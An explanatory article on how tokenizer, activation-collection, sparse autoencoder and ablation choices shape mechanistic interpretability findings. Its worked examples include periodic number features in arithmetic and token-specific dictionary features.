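# How unreported tokenization and preprocessing choices change interpretability results

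## From text to an interpretability result: the steps and the choices in them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal workings of neural networks produce their outputs. In a language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, a researcher might look for an internal signal that marks legal vocabulary, or for the few components that identify which person a sentence is about. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

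Before an interpretability analysis can start, researchers have to choose how to split the text into tokens, which text to run through the model, which layer to look at and how to handle awkward values. Most of these choices are reasonable, but the alternatives usually are too, and researchers seldom try them all. Sometimes they don't report the choice in the paper.

The prompt "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" illustrates the steps. A competent model continues with "Bob". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses this example in an early demonstration of the methods below.

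### Cutting the sentence into tokens

Before text reaches a language model, a fixed procedure called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and gives each one an ID number. The model then looks up a vector for each number. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression technique that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted to splitting words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015).

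BPE starts from single characters. It counts every adjacent pair of symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for as many rounds as the user chooses. Sennrich and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on a toy text containing "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times, with a dot marking the end of each word. In the first count, the pairs "e" and "s", "s" and "t", and "t" and the dot each occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest", so the first three merges build "est·". The pair "w" and "e" began with a count of eight, but six of those "e"s are now part of "est·". The most frequent pairs are now "l" and "o", and "o" and "w", at seven each, so the fourth and fifth merges build "low". Three more merges build "newest·".

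| Word | Single characters | BPE after 5 merges | BPE after 8 merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| newest | n / e / w / e / s / t / · | n / e / w / est· | newest· |
| lowest | l / o / w / e / s / t / · | low / est· | low / est· |
| lower | l / o / w / e / r / · | low / e / r / · | low / e / r / · |

The word "lowest" never occurs in the toy text, yet the tokenizer splits it into two sensible pieces. Sennrich and colleagues wanted this ability to represent unfamiliar words with a fixed vocabulary. But "newest" is four tokens after the fifth merge and one after the eighth, and no property of English determines when to stop merging. Character-level tokenization avoids that decision, though it produces much longer sequences.

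*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes several tokenizer settings besides the number of merges. Most tokenizers forbid merges across spaces, so "New York" can never be one of their tokens. GPT-2's rules split "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while those of BLOOM, a multilingual model, allow it to stay whole. Many tokenizers treat "hello" with and without a leading space as different tokens. The 14 tokenizers compared in the paper have vocabularies ranging from 259 entries to more than 256,000.

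Model developers often skip all this and reuse an existing tokenizer. Meta's OPT models use GPT-2's tokenizer, and the Pythia models, which Cunningham and colleagues studied, use GPT-NeoX-20B's. According to *Beyond Text Compression* (2025), developers rarely document why they chose the tokenizer they reused.

### Collecting activations

The sentence about Alice and Bob has 15 tokens if the tokenizer makes each word and punctuation mark a token, and 60 if it makes each character, including spaces, a token.

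A transformer, the standard architecture, keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. An analyst chooses a layer and copies the vector after it. This copy is called an activation, and it has 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M. Each token's vector also depends on earlier tokens, so the activation at the second "Alice" can contain the information that the name has already occurred.

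Fifteen vectors are too few to learn from, so the analyst runs a large body of text through the model and stores millions or billions of them. The analyst must choose the text, the layer and the number of tokens per input (the context length). Some tokenizers also add a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, and the analyst must decide whether to include its activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, give their main settings in one short paragraph. They used layer 8 of GPT-2 small and a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, with inputs of 64 tokens. They subtracted the average of each vector's entries from that vector, then rescaled it to length one. An input of 64 tokens can hold the Alice sentence four times if tokens are words, but barely once if they are characters.

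The rescaling matters because the next step penalizes squared error. Without it, an activation a hundred times longer than its neighbours, with the same proportional error, would add ten thousand times as much to the total. Vectors with extremely large entries do occur, often at the first token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies them.

### Breaking activations into features

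The single entries of an activation tend not to have a clean meaning. A common explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction in the space, and this works because only a few are present at any one time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation x from a few entries of a large dictionary:

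z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E is the encoder matrix, D is the decoder matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector z has one entry per dictionary feature, which gives that feature's strength on the current token. The columns of D are the features' directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction.

Something has to keep most of z at zero. The older way adds an L1 penalty to the training loss:

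loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The last term is the sum of all the feature strengths, multiplied by a price λ that the analyst sets. It has a side effect, because it pulls every active feature below its proper strength. Take a token on which a single feature, with a direction of length one, is present at strength a. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, and its minimum lies at z = a − λ/2. Gao and colleagues preferred TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries:

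z = TopK(E(x − b))

With k = 2, encoder outputs of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 become 3.0, 1.2, 0 and 0. The analyst now controls sparsity directly, but a comma gets the same number of features as a rare surname.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, point out that objectives of this kind reward only reconstruction and sparsity. A dictionary can do well on both without matching the structure an analyst is looking for. Gao and colleagues mention an extreme case, in which an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no interesting structure.

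### Scoring the reconstruction

Two measures of SAE quality come up constantly. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which Gao and colleagues report as normalized mean squared error, is

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation and both sums run over all tokens in the test text. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always outputs the mean scores 1. The denominator depends on the activations in the sample, so the same raw error gives a better FVU on more varied activations.

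The other measure is the rise in cross-entropy when the reconstruction x̂ replaces x at the chosen layer. Cross-entropy is the model's average penalty for failing to predict the actual next token. The analyst records it on the same text with and without the replacement. The rise indicates how much information the SAE lost that the model needed.

A raw rise in loss is hard to interpret, so some researchers convert it to a percentage, with 100% for the intact model and 0% for a model whose activations at that layer are all set to zero. On this scale, the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million features on GPT-4, scores 98.2%. They also report that with the SAE's reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss is what they would expect from a model with 10% of its pretraining compute. A reader who saw only the percentage would get a very different impression of the SAE, because zeroing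 the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores high.

### Describing a feature

A trained SAE has thousands or millions of unlabelled features. Cunningham and colleagues labelled theirs automatically by giving GPT-4 samples of text on which a feature was active and having it write a description. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's strength on other text, and the correlation between predicted and actual strengths was the feature's score. Among the first five features from one layer of their model, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

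One of the clearest features is active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly made a following "s" less likely, as in "let's". This result depends on a tokenizer that gives the apostrophe its own token. If the tokenizer kept "let's" as one token, the feature would have no separate apostrophe to fire on there.

The examples behind a description matter too. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" is much too broad, but it scores highly on a common automatic test. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which human annotators gave the same direction in BERT, an older language model, very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. They recommend treating every description as a hypothesis until it is tested.

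### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task by itself. For the Alice sentence, a circuit claim would be that certain attention heads (the components that move information between positions) are enough to produce "Bob". The analyst tests this by ablation, replacing the values of everything outside the circuit and checking whether the model still produces "Bob".

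Ablating a component requires choosing a value to replace its output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that mapped this circuit in GPT-2 small, used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average value over a reference set of sentences, after finding that replacing it with zero gave noisy results. The result then depends on the reference set. In every sentence of the task one name occurs twice, so an average over those sentences still contains the information that a name repeats, which the model needs to answer. The study therefore averaged over similar sentences in which no name repeats.

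Other options include the component's value on a random other input (resample ablation), its value on a matched sentence with a different name (counterfactual ablation), and the constant that reduces the model's performance least (optimal ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares these methods on this task by measuring the gap between the circuit and the full model. For circuits of 1,000 connections, the gap under optimal ablation was 32% smaller than under counterfactual ablation, 62% smaller than under mean ablation and 88% smaller than under resample ablation.

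Analysts also ablate SAE features, and must then choose how to apply the edit. If z′ is the edited list of feature strengths, they can replace the activation x with Dz′ + b, or add only the change to get x + D(z′ − z). Replacing x also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the measured effect then mixes the edit with the reconstruction error.

### Changing the model and changing the measurement

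| Step | Typical choices | What they change |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Number of merges, text it learns from, rules for spaces, digits and contractions | The model |
| Model training | Training text, deduplication, seed | The model |
| Collecting activations | Text, layer, context length, positions to drop | The measurement |
| Normalization | Centering, rescaling, filtering | The measurement |
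| SAE | Dictionary size, L1 or TopK, λ or k, seed | The measurement |
| Feature description | Which examples, who or what writes the label | The measurement |
| Circuit | Prompts, replacement values, score, size of circuit | The measurement |

Changing the tokenizer changes the model, because the model learns its weights on that tokenizer's output. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, data mix and matching initial weights, varying only the tokenizer. They tested the models on questions with changes such as typos, foreign keyboard layouts and unusual formatting. Relative to clean questions, accuracy fell by an average of 17% with the most robust tokenizer and 27% with the least robust. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers 123 models and 54 tokenizers, and finds that tokenizer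 choice has an effect in every language, with the largest effects where training data is scarce.

Even the 14-model comparison could not vary the tokenizer without also varying the amount of training text. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, which is roughly 100 gigabytes of text for a byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes for Gemma-2's. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text and concluded that the amount did not explain the differences in robustness.

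If an interpretability finding holds in one of those models and fails in another, both observations can be correct because the networks are different. The finding is then less general than its authors may have hoped. A difference between networks can't explain why two SAEs on the same layer of the same model disagree. Either one measurement is faulty, or the finding was partly about the SAE and its data. Sharkey and colleagues consider the dependence of SAE features on their training text a real defect in a method that people hoped would find a network's fundamental units.

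The same operation, such as deduplication, can produce a different model if applied to the language model's training text, or change only the measurement if applied to the SAE's training text. An analyst can also tokenize a familiar string in an unusual way before giving it to a trained model. This doesn't change the weights, but few such inputs may have appeared in training.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

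Psychologists ran into a similar problem earlier. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reported an experiment in which students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" turned out to be almost a year and a half younger than students who heard another song (p = 0.040). The participants were real and the statistics were legitimate, but the report left out details that the paper then restored. The researchers had tested 34 students, not 20, and had dropped a third song. They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. They had asked ten questions that the first version left out, and had adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

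Simmons and colleagues call such open choices researcher degrees of freedom. In simulations on random data, they combined four common ones: which outcome to analyse, when to stop collecting data, whether to control for gender, and which conditions to report. The false positive rate rose from the nominal 5% to 61%. They think researchers who face ambiguous decisions and want a result sincerely persuade themselves that the option that worked was the right one.

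Their remedy is disclosure, but Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, go further and ask researchers to run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. They tried this on a published claim that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether the women are single. Five decisions, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile, yielded 120 defensible data sets from the same 275 women, and the effect was significant in 7 of them. Preregistration would not have exposed this, because researchers who commit to one combination in advance leave the other 119 unexamined. Short et al. (2026), in a guide to the method, describe such choices as often defensible but rarely grounded in strong theory.

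The multiverse method can also be used in interpretability, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applies it to circuits. The 61% figure does not apply there, because interpretability results are more often descriptions, scores or lists of components than p-values.

Whether a choice is undisclosed or disclosed but untested also matters, and the seven cases that follow include both. The dropped song was undisclosed, so no reader of the first report could have asked about it, and a fuller methods section would have solved the problem. Gao and colleagues disclose their 64-token inputs, but they used that length in all their experiments, so their results don't show what longer inputs would have done. Finding out would require training the SAE again with longer inputs.

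## Numbers split into digits or kept whole

A language model may receive the number 578 as one token or three. PaLM, the first Llama models and the Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

Several of the best-known studies of arithmetic inside language models use only numbers that fit in one token, so that each number has a single vector to analyse. The researchers disclosed this restriction, but later experiments suggest that it shaped one of their main conclusions.

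### Periodic number features

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported that language models represent numbers partly through periodic features. A feature with period 2 alternates between even and odd numbers, and one with period 10 has the same value for numbers that share a last digit. These are called Fourier features after Fourier analysis, which splits a signal into waves.

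Their main model was GPT-2-XL, which they trained further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93" until it answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly. They found fast waves inside the model, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and slow waves that track the rough size of the answer. For 15 and 93, the slow waves put the answer near 108, and the fast waves favour nearby numbers with the right last digit.

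Ablation supported this account. Removing the fast waves from the output of every layer cut accuracy to 27%, and removing the slow waves cut it to 6%. The sizes of the errors also supported the account. The model missed by 10, 50 or 100 without the slow waves in its MLP layers (which process each position separately), and by less than 6 without the fast waves in its attention layers.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the same network from scratch on addition alone. It reached 94.44% accuracy but showed no Fourier features, and they concluded that pre-training on ordinary text is crucial for the mechanism. They kept the numbers being added to 260 or below so that every answer would be a single token, since GPT-2's tokenizer has a token for every whole number only up to 520.

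Kantamneni and Tegmark (*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, 2025) found a related structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe it as a helix made of a straight line and circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To check that the models use it, they took an activation from one sum, rebuilt it from the helix formula alone, and inserted it while the model was computing another sum. This pushed the model towards the first sum's answer almost as strongly as inserting the original activation did. They, too, used only single-token numbers, "for simplicity".

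### What a spike shows

The Fourier test is usually run on embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for its tokens before any layer has done its work. Write e(n) for the embedding of the number n, and take the N = 1,000 numbers from 0 to 999. For a period T, the test computes

F(1/T) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) · exp(−2πi n/T)

The terms of this sum reinforce each other if the entries of e(n) rise and fall with period T, and mostly cancel otherwise. The power at T is the squared length of F(1/T), and a spike is a power well above that of the neighbouring periods.

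A linear probe tests something more useful, namely whether a simple classifier can read n mod T (the remainder when T divides n) from the embedding. For T = 10 the remainder is the last digit. Guessing is right half the time for T = 2 but only a tenth of the time for T = 10, so Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, correct for it with a score called Cohen's κ:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

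Guessing gives a κ of 0% and a perfect probe gives 100%. A κ of 85% for T = 10 means the probe gets 86.5% of the last digits right.

Fu and colleagues, who include all the authors of the 2024 paper, prove that a spike is necessary for a working probe but not sufficient. For the first half, sort the numbers into T groups by remainder. Let μᵣ be the average embedding of group r, μ the overall average, and Φ the total power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on). Then

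Φ / N = (1/T) Σ ‖μᵣ − μ‖²

With no power at these periods, all the groups have the same average. Logistic regression, the probe in these experiments, then finds no direction that separates them and performs at chance.

For the second half, they construct an embedding with a single entry:

e(n) = A · (last digit of n) + B · (n without its last digit)

In a simple example, each number from 0 to 999 is placed on a line at A times its last digit plus B times the number formed by its other digits. With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the numbers ending in 7 run from 35 to 37.97 and those ending in 8 start at 40, so a linear probe can identify every last digit correctly. If B is 31 instead, 17 moves from 35.03 to 66, between 20 at 62 and 21 at 67. The ten last digits are then mixed along the whole line, and no linear probe gets more than about 11% right. The Fourier power at period 10 is the same in both cases,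 because changing B shifts the average position for each last digit by the same amount.

The same thing can happen in real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of entries. The group averages can differ while the numbers within each group vary far more along the same directions. The power spectrum adds up all directions, so it cannot reveal this.

### The same spikes with and without a working probe

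To test whether this happens in practice, Fu and colleagues trained several models of around 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They used Llama 3's tokenizer, so every number up to 999 was one token. One model was a transformer, and another was an LSTM, an older design that passes a running memory from each token to the next.

The transformer and the LSTM both had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, and the LSTM had more power at period 10. But probes on the transformer reached a κ of 96% for T = 2 and 85% for T = 10, while probes on the LSTM stayed at chance for every T tested.

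The LSTM's spikes seem to reflect little more than how often each number occurs. The number frequencies in the training text themselves have spikes at the same periods, presumably because people write round numbers more often. Fu and colleagues also replaced every number in the text with a random draw from those frequencies, which removed any connection between a number and its surroundings. A transformer trained on this text still had the spikes, but its probes did no better than chance.

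The probe's success also depended on how much text the model could see at once during training. Fu and colleagues cut the same text into separate windows of different lengths:

| Training context (tokens) | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 47.4% |
| 8 | 51.7% |
| 64 | 72.0% |
| 1,024 | 85.4% |

The spikes in the spectrum hardly changed. The optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training, also mattered. The transformer scored 85.4% with Muon and 72.1% with the more common AdamW, while Mamba-2, a modern recurrent model, did slightly better with AdamW. A researcher who looked only at the spectrum would have missed all these differences.

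### Nine-digit sums and three-digit sums

Fu and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on addition alone, with two seeds for each optimizer. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits and took up to three tokens each. In the other, every number and every sum was at most 999 and took one token.

With nine-digit numbers, the probes for T = 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect under both optimizers. With three-digit numbers, they stayed near chance, and the spectrum varied with the optimizer and seed. One AdamW run suddenly learned to add pairs it had not seen in training, but the other never did.

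The explanation starts from the fact that a tokenizer with three-digit tokens effectively writes numbers in base 1,000. Consider 482,715 + 136,498. The right-hand blocks add up to 715 + 498 = 1,213, but a block has room for only three digits, so the model must write 213 and carry 1. The left-hand blocks give 482 + 136 + 1 = 619. In general, if aᵢ and bᵢ are the blocks of the two numbers, each block of the answer is

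cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + carryᵢ) mod 1000

where the carry is 0 or 1, and always 0 for the rightmost block. Every output token is therefore the answer to a sum modulo 1,000. Since 2, 5 and 10 divide 1,000, a model that gets the block right has also got its remainders for those numbers right. These models use one matrix both for embeddings and for scoring output tokens, so the training pressure acts on the embeddings directly.

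In the three-digit task, the sums never exceed 999, and nothing wraps around. The training examples would be the same if the rule were addition modulo 1,111, so they don't particularly favor a model that arranges its numbers by last digit.

The derivation assumes that the blocks line up from the right. Some tokenizers cut from the left, turning 1234 into 123 and 4. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites earlier work in which cutting from the left made arithmetic less accurate.

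The two tasks differ in more than tokenization. The three-digit task has only about 500,000 distinct sums, and the models went through them roughly a thousand times. Fu and colleagues therefore also ran six-digit addition with two tokenizers, one with tokens of up to three digits and one with a single token for most six-digit numbers. Only the first tokenizer produced the spikes and the working probes. This comparison is better but still imperfect, because the second tokenizer needs nearly a million number tokens and the model sees each of them far less often.

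Wrapping around cannot be the whole explanation either. When Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in base 15, the probes worked for T = 3, 5 and 15. The probes failed in base 16, even though sums wrap around there too. The proposed reason is that a model can solve two smaller problems separately when the base splits into two smaller factors with no common divisor greater than 1, as 10 (2 × 5) and 15 (3 × 5) do but 16 does not.

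These results undercut the 2024 conclusion that pre-training is crucial for Fourier features. The network that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch lacked these features, but it only had to produce single-token answers. The nine-digit models also had no pre-training, yet they developed the features. Models can learn them from pre-training on ordinary text or from training on addition across several tokens.

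### Reading a number and writing one

A tokenizer determines both how a model reads numbers and how it writes them. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) separates the two and argues that how the model writes numbers matters more.

Baeumel and colleagues use the example 347 + 231 = 578. A model that writes whole numbers must produce all three digits of 578 in one step. If it answers 579, training penalizes the whole token and gives no credit for the correct 5 and 7. A model that writes one digit at a time takes three steps, and training corrects each digit separately. They call this output supervision.

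They trained small transformers (four layers, 3.4 million parameters) on sums up to 999 in all four combinations of reading and writing. They first reversed the digits, so the models wrote 578 as 8, 7, 5. People add on paper in this order, and no digit then depends on a later one. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best checkpoints (saved versions of a model) in each condition. It also shows which digits of the result a linear probe could read from the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the model starts its answer.

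| Reads | Writes | Correct answers | Result digits readable at the equals sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100.0% | Units |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | Units |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | All three, the units less clearly |

The accuracies in the table don't support Baeumel and colleagues' conclusion that output tokenization drives performance and input tokenization hardly matters. Switching the output from digits to whole numbers lowers accuracy by 1.1 points if the model reads digits and 13.3 if it reads whole numbers. Switching the input lowers it by almost the same amounts, 1.4 points if the model writes digits and 13.6 if it writes whole numbers. By these numbers, input and output tokenization matter about equally, and accuracy drops a lot only when both use whole numbers. The training curves across all ten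 seeds support their conclusion better, because models that write numbers the same way have similar curves.

The probes are the strongest evidence. In models that output one digit at a time, probes could barely read the tens and hundreds digits at the equals sign, with final-layer accuracies between 0.10 and 0.18, where chance is 0.10. In models that output each number as a single token, probes could read all three digits by the last layer. How the input was tokenized made little difference. Baeumel and colleagues had predicted this with their minimal computation hypothesis, which holds that a model computes what its next token requires and is under no direct pressure to compute more.

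### The usual digit order

The reversed order is a special case, and Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment with the digits in their usual, "big-endian" order. The first digit can now depend on later ones. In 347 + 285 = 632, a model can't write the 6 without knowing that 4 + 8 produces a carry. Training still rewards only one digit at a time, but the task requires looking ahead. The final-layer probes on the models that write digits changed as follows:

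| Reads | Second digit, reversed order | Second digit, usual order | Third digit, reversed order | Third digit, usual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Whole numbers | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

So these models compute some information about later digits when predicting the current one requires it. Baeumel and colleagues see this as compatible with their hypothesis, because the extra information helps predict the next token. That seems fair, but this interpretation makes the hypothesis harder to apply outside arithmetic, where it is seldom clear what information is required to predict the next token.

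The table also shows an effect of the input. Among models that write digits, the second digit is much easier to read in those that take whole numbers as input. Accuracy supports the output account better with digits in the usual order than it did with digits reversed. The selected checkpoints that write digits all scored 100%, against averages of about 96% and 90% for those that write whole numbers. The comparison between the two orders calls for some caution, because the average for models that both take in and write whole numbers rose from 85% to 90% between the experiments, even though digit order makes no difference to them.

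### Digit pathways in larger models

Large commercial models use one tokenizer for both input and output, so nobody can repeat this experiment on them directly. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence in *Modular Arithmetic*, where they looked for groups of neurons that handle the units, tens or hundreds.

They first ran Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B on a thousand additions and a thousand subtractions without carries. For each neuron in the relevant MLP layers, they measured how well its activation distinguished the single-digit sums at one position, such as 7 + 1 in the units, and kept the neurons above a threshold. Then they swapped the activations of these neurons between problems. If a group of neurons handles the units, replacing its activations on "347 + 231 =" with those from "261 + 512 =" should change the answer from 578 to 573, because the second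 sum, 773, ends in 3.

In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The groups have a fairly specific effect, but they don't account for the whole mechanism, especially in the larger model.

All three of these models represent a three-digit number as a single token, and each had a group of neurons for every digit position. Gemma 2 9B gives each digit its own token. At the end of the prompt, it had a hundreds group that covered 70–90% of the neurons in each layer, a tens group that was large in only four layers, and no units group. Baeumel and colleagues (2026) summarize this as three pathways in each of the first three models and one in Gemma 2 9B.

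This is what we would expect from output supervision, because at the equals sign Gemma has to produce only the 5. But "one" leaves out the short-lived tens group, which may be checking for a carry. That reading fits *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025), which found that large models look only one digit ahead and fail when a carry has to travel further. The contrast also rests on a single digit-by-digit model, Gemma, which differs from the other three in training data and architecture too.

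Some findings about numbers hold across tokenizers. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) trained a separate probe for each digit, with the ten possible values arranged on a circle. The probes recovered all the digits with an average accuracy of 0.91 in Llama 3 8B, which has whole-number tokens, and 0.92 in Mistral 7B, which has digit tokens. Probes for most other bases had an accuracy of 0.2 or less. This is compatible with the Gemma result because the probes read a number already in the prompt, whereas the units group was missing for an answer Gemma hadn't written yet.

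### From small models to large ones

Zhou and colleagues' 2024 claim about periodic features was right for their model, GPT-2-XL, but the spikes in the spectra could not have established it alone. Fu and colleagues ran their linear probe on eight pre-trained models, including GPT-2-XL, with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, and every κ for T = 2, 5 and 10 was above 98%. Neither Zhou and colleagues' ablations nor Kantamneni and Tegmark's activation swaps depend on the spikes being meaningful.

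The representations also extend beyond single tokens. For numbers up to 999,999, the probes on the middle layers of seven of the models scored above 97% for the same three values of T. These scores don't show whether the models add such numbers in the way described by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who only tested sums that fit in one token. Both early teams disclosed the restriction to single tokens, but only 11 of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed mention how their models tokenize numbers.

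A model can be good at arithmetic without periodic features. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe built around sine and cosine waves to read the exact value of number embeddings. The probe was nearly perfect on most models in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, all of which have a token for every number up to 999. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. A follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), reports wave-like representations in six models from three families when the numbers appear in ordinary sentences. The pattern is common, but models with the same tokenizer design can differ in whether they show it.

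Large models can learn remainders that aren't tied to decimal notation, which results from small models alone might not show. The 300-million-parameter transformers that Fu and colleagues trained on text stayed near chance for T = 3, 7 and 9, but Llama 3 8B scored 99.8% for T = 3, and DeepSeek-V3, the largest model they tested, scored 84.4% for T = 7 and 92.0% for T = 9.

The LSTM result is less exposed to this problem, because one counterexample is enough to show that spikes don't guarantee a working probe. The output-supervision argument falls in between. Standard training scores one output token at a time in a model of any size, so what counts as one token always affects what the model must work out in a single step, but how much this matters in a large model is unknown. Baeumel and colleagues point out that later training may reward whole solutions instead of single tokens, and that a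 model allowed to write out intermediate steps no longer has to work out the answer in one step.

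## How much of a sparse dictionary describes the tokenizer

The arithmetic experiments tested one kind of content with different tokenizers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) covers many more kinds. Every activation belongs to a token and partly encodes that token's identity. Some features in the SAE's dictionary track little besides this identity, though people tend to read the dictionary as a list of the model's concepts. The more of these features a dictionary has, the more it would probably change if the model read single characters.

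### Features that respond to a single token

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated how common such features are in RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. To remove context, they gave the model single tokens preceded only by the BOS token. At layer 8, 76% of the features activated on at least one token.

That figure alone overstates the problem, because a feature for cooking in general should also activate on a lone "recipe". Dooms and Wilhelm also tried to predict which tokens activate each feature. Among the 76%, they correctly predicted the top token for 39% of features and at least one token for 66%, or about 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary. Overall, they estimate that 35–45% of features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

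They labelled the first 21 features of a layer 8 SAE by hand. Nine follow one token or two forms of a word, including "told", "example" and "Ste", and four follow a small group such as "weeks", "months" and "years". The percentages don't separate features for words like "told", which is a word under any tokenizer, from features for tokens like "Ste", which is a unit only because BPE merges made it one.

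A minority of the layer 8 features didn't respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. On inspection, these features had more interesting meanings than the others.

### Why common strings take up so much room

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute token-specific features to the training data. An activation depends mostly on the last few tokens. The vector GPT-2 small computes from only the last three is usually close to the one it computes from the full text. Some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others. The SAE therefore trains repeatedly on near-copies of the vector for "of the", and a feature that reconstructs it well lowers the loss more than a feature for a rare idea. Consistent with this, reconstruction error was lower for more common tokens in all three layers they examined, and common sequences needed fewer active features. Larger dictionaries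 had more features for specific tokens.

The sparsity penalty may add to the effect. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse an activation with two parts. One is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", along a single direction. The other is the rest of the reasoning, which varies from passage to passage and spreads over n directions with total strength b. Under an L1 penalty λ, the expected energy (sum of squares) that survives from the second part is at most

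b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / 2b

Suppose the cue and the second part each have strength 1, and the second part is spread over n = 100 directions, so its typical strength in each direction is 0.1. With λ = 0.4, the penalty subtracts 0.2 from every strength and sets any strength below 0.2 to zero. The cue's strength falls to 0.8, while the second part keeps at most 5.4% of its energy, or less than 0.01% with 400 directions. This is a toy model with a dictionary fixed in advance, and Ma and colleagues use it only to motivate an experiment.

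In the experiment, they looked for "reasoning features" as several earlier studies had, by ranking features on how differently they activate on reasoning and other text. They took the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Then they inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features, depending on the combination.

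These shares apply only to the top-ranked candidates, not to whole dictionaries. They also concern words more than tokenizers. Labeling a feature "reconsidering" when it activates on the word "wait" is a mistake, but the same mistake could occur with a character-level model.

### A separate lookup for each token

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to give the SAE the token for free. They add a table with one learned vector T(t) for every token t in the vocabulary:

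x̂ = Dz + b + T(t)

The encoder stays the same. The table starts from the activation the model produces for each token alone, scaled by half, and the dictionary only has to reconstruct what the table doesn't.

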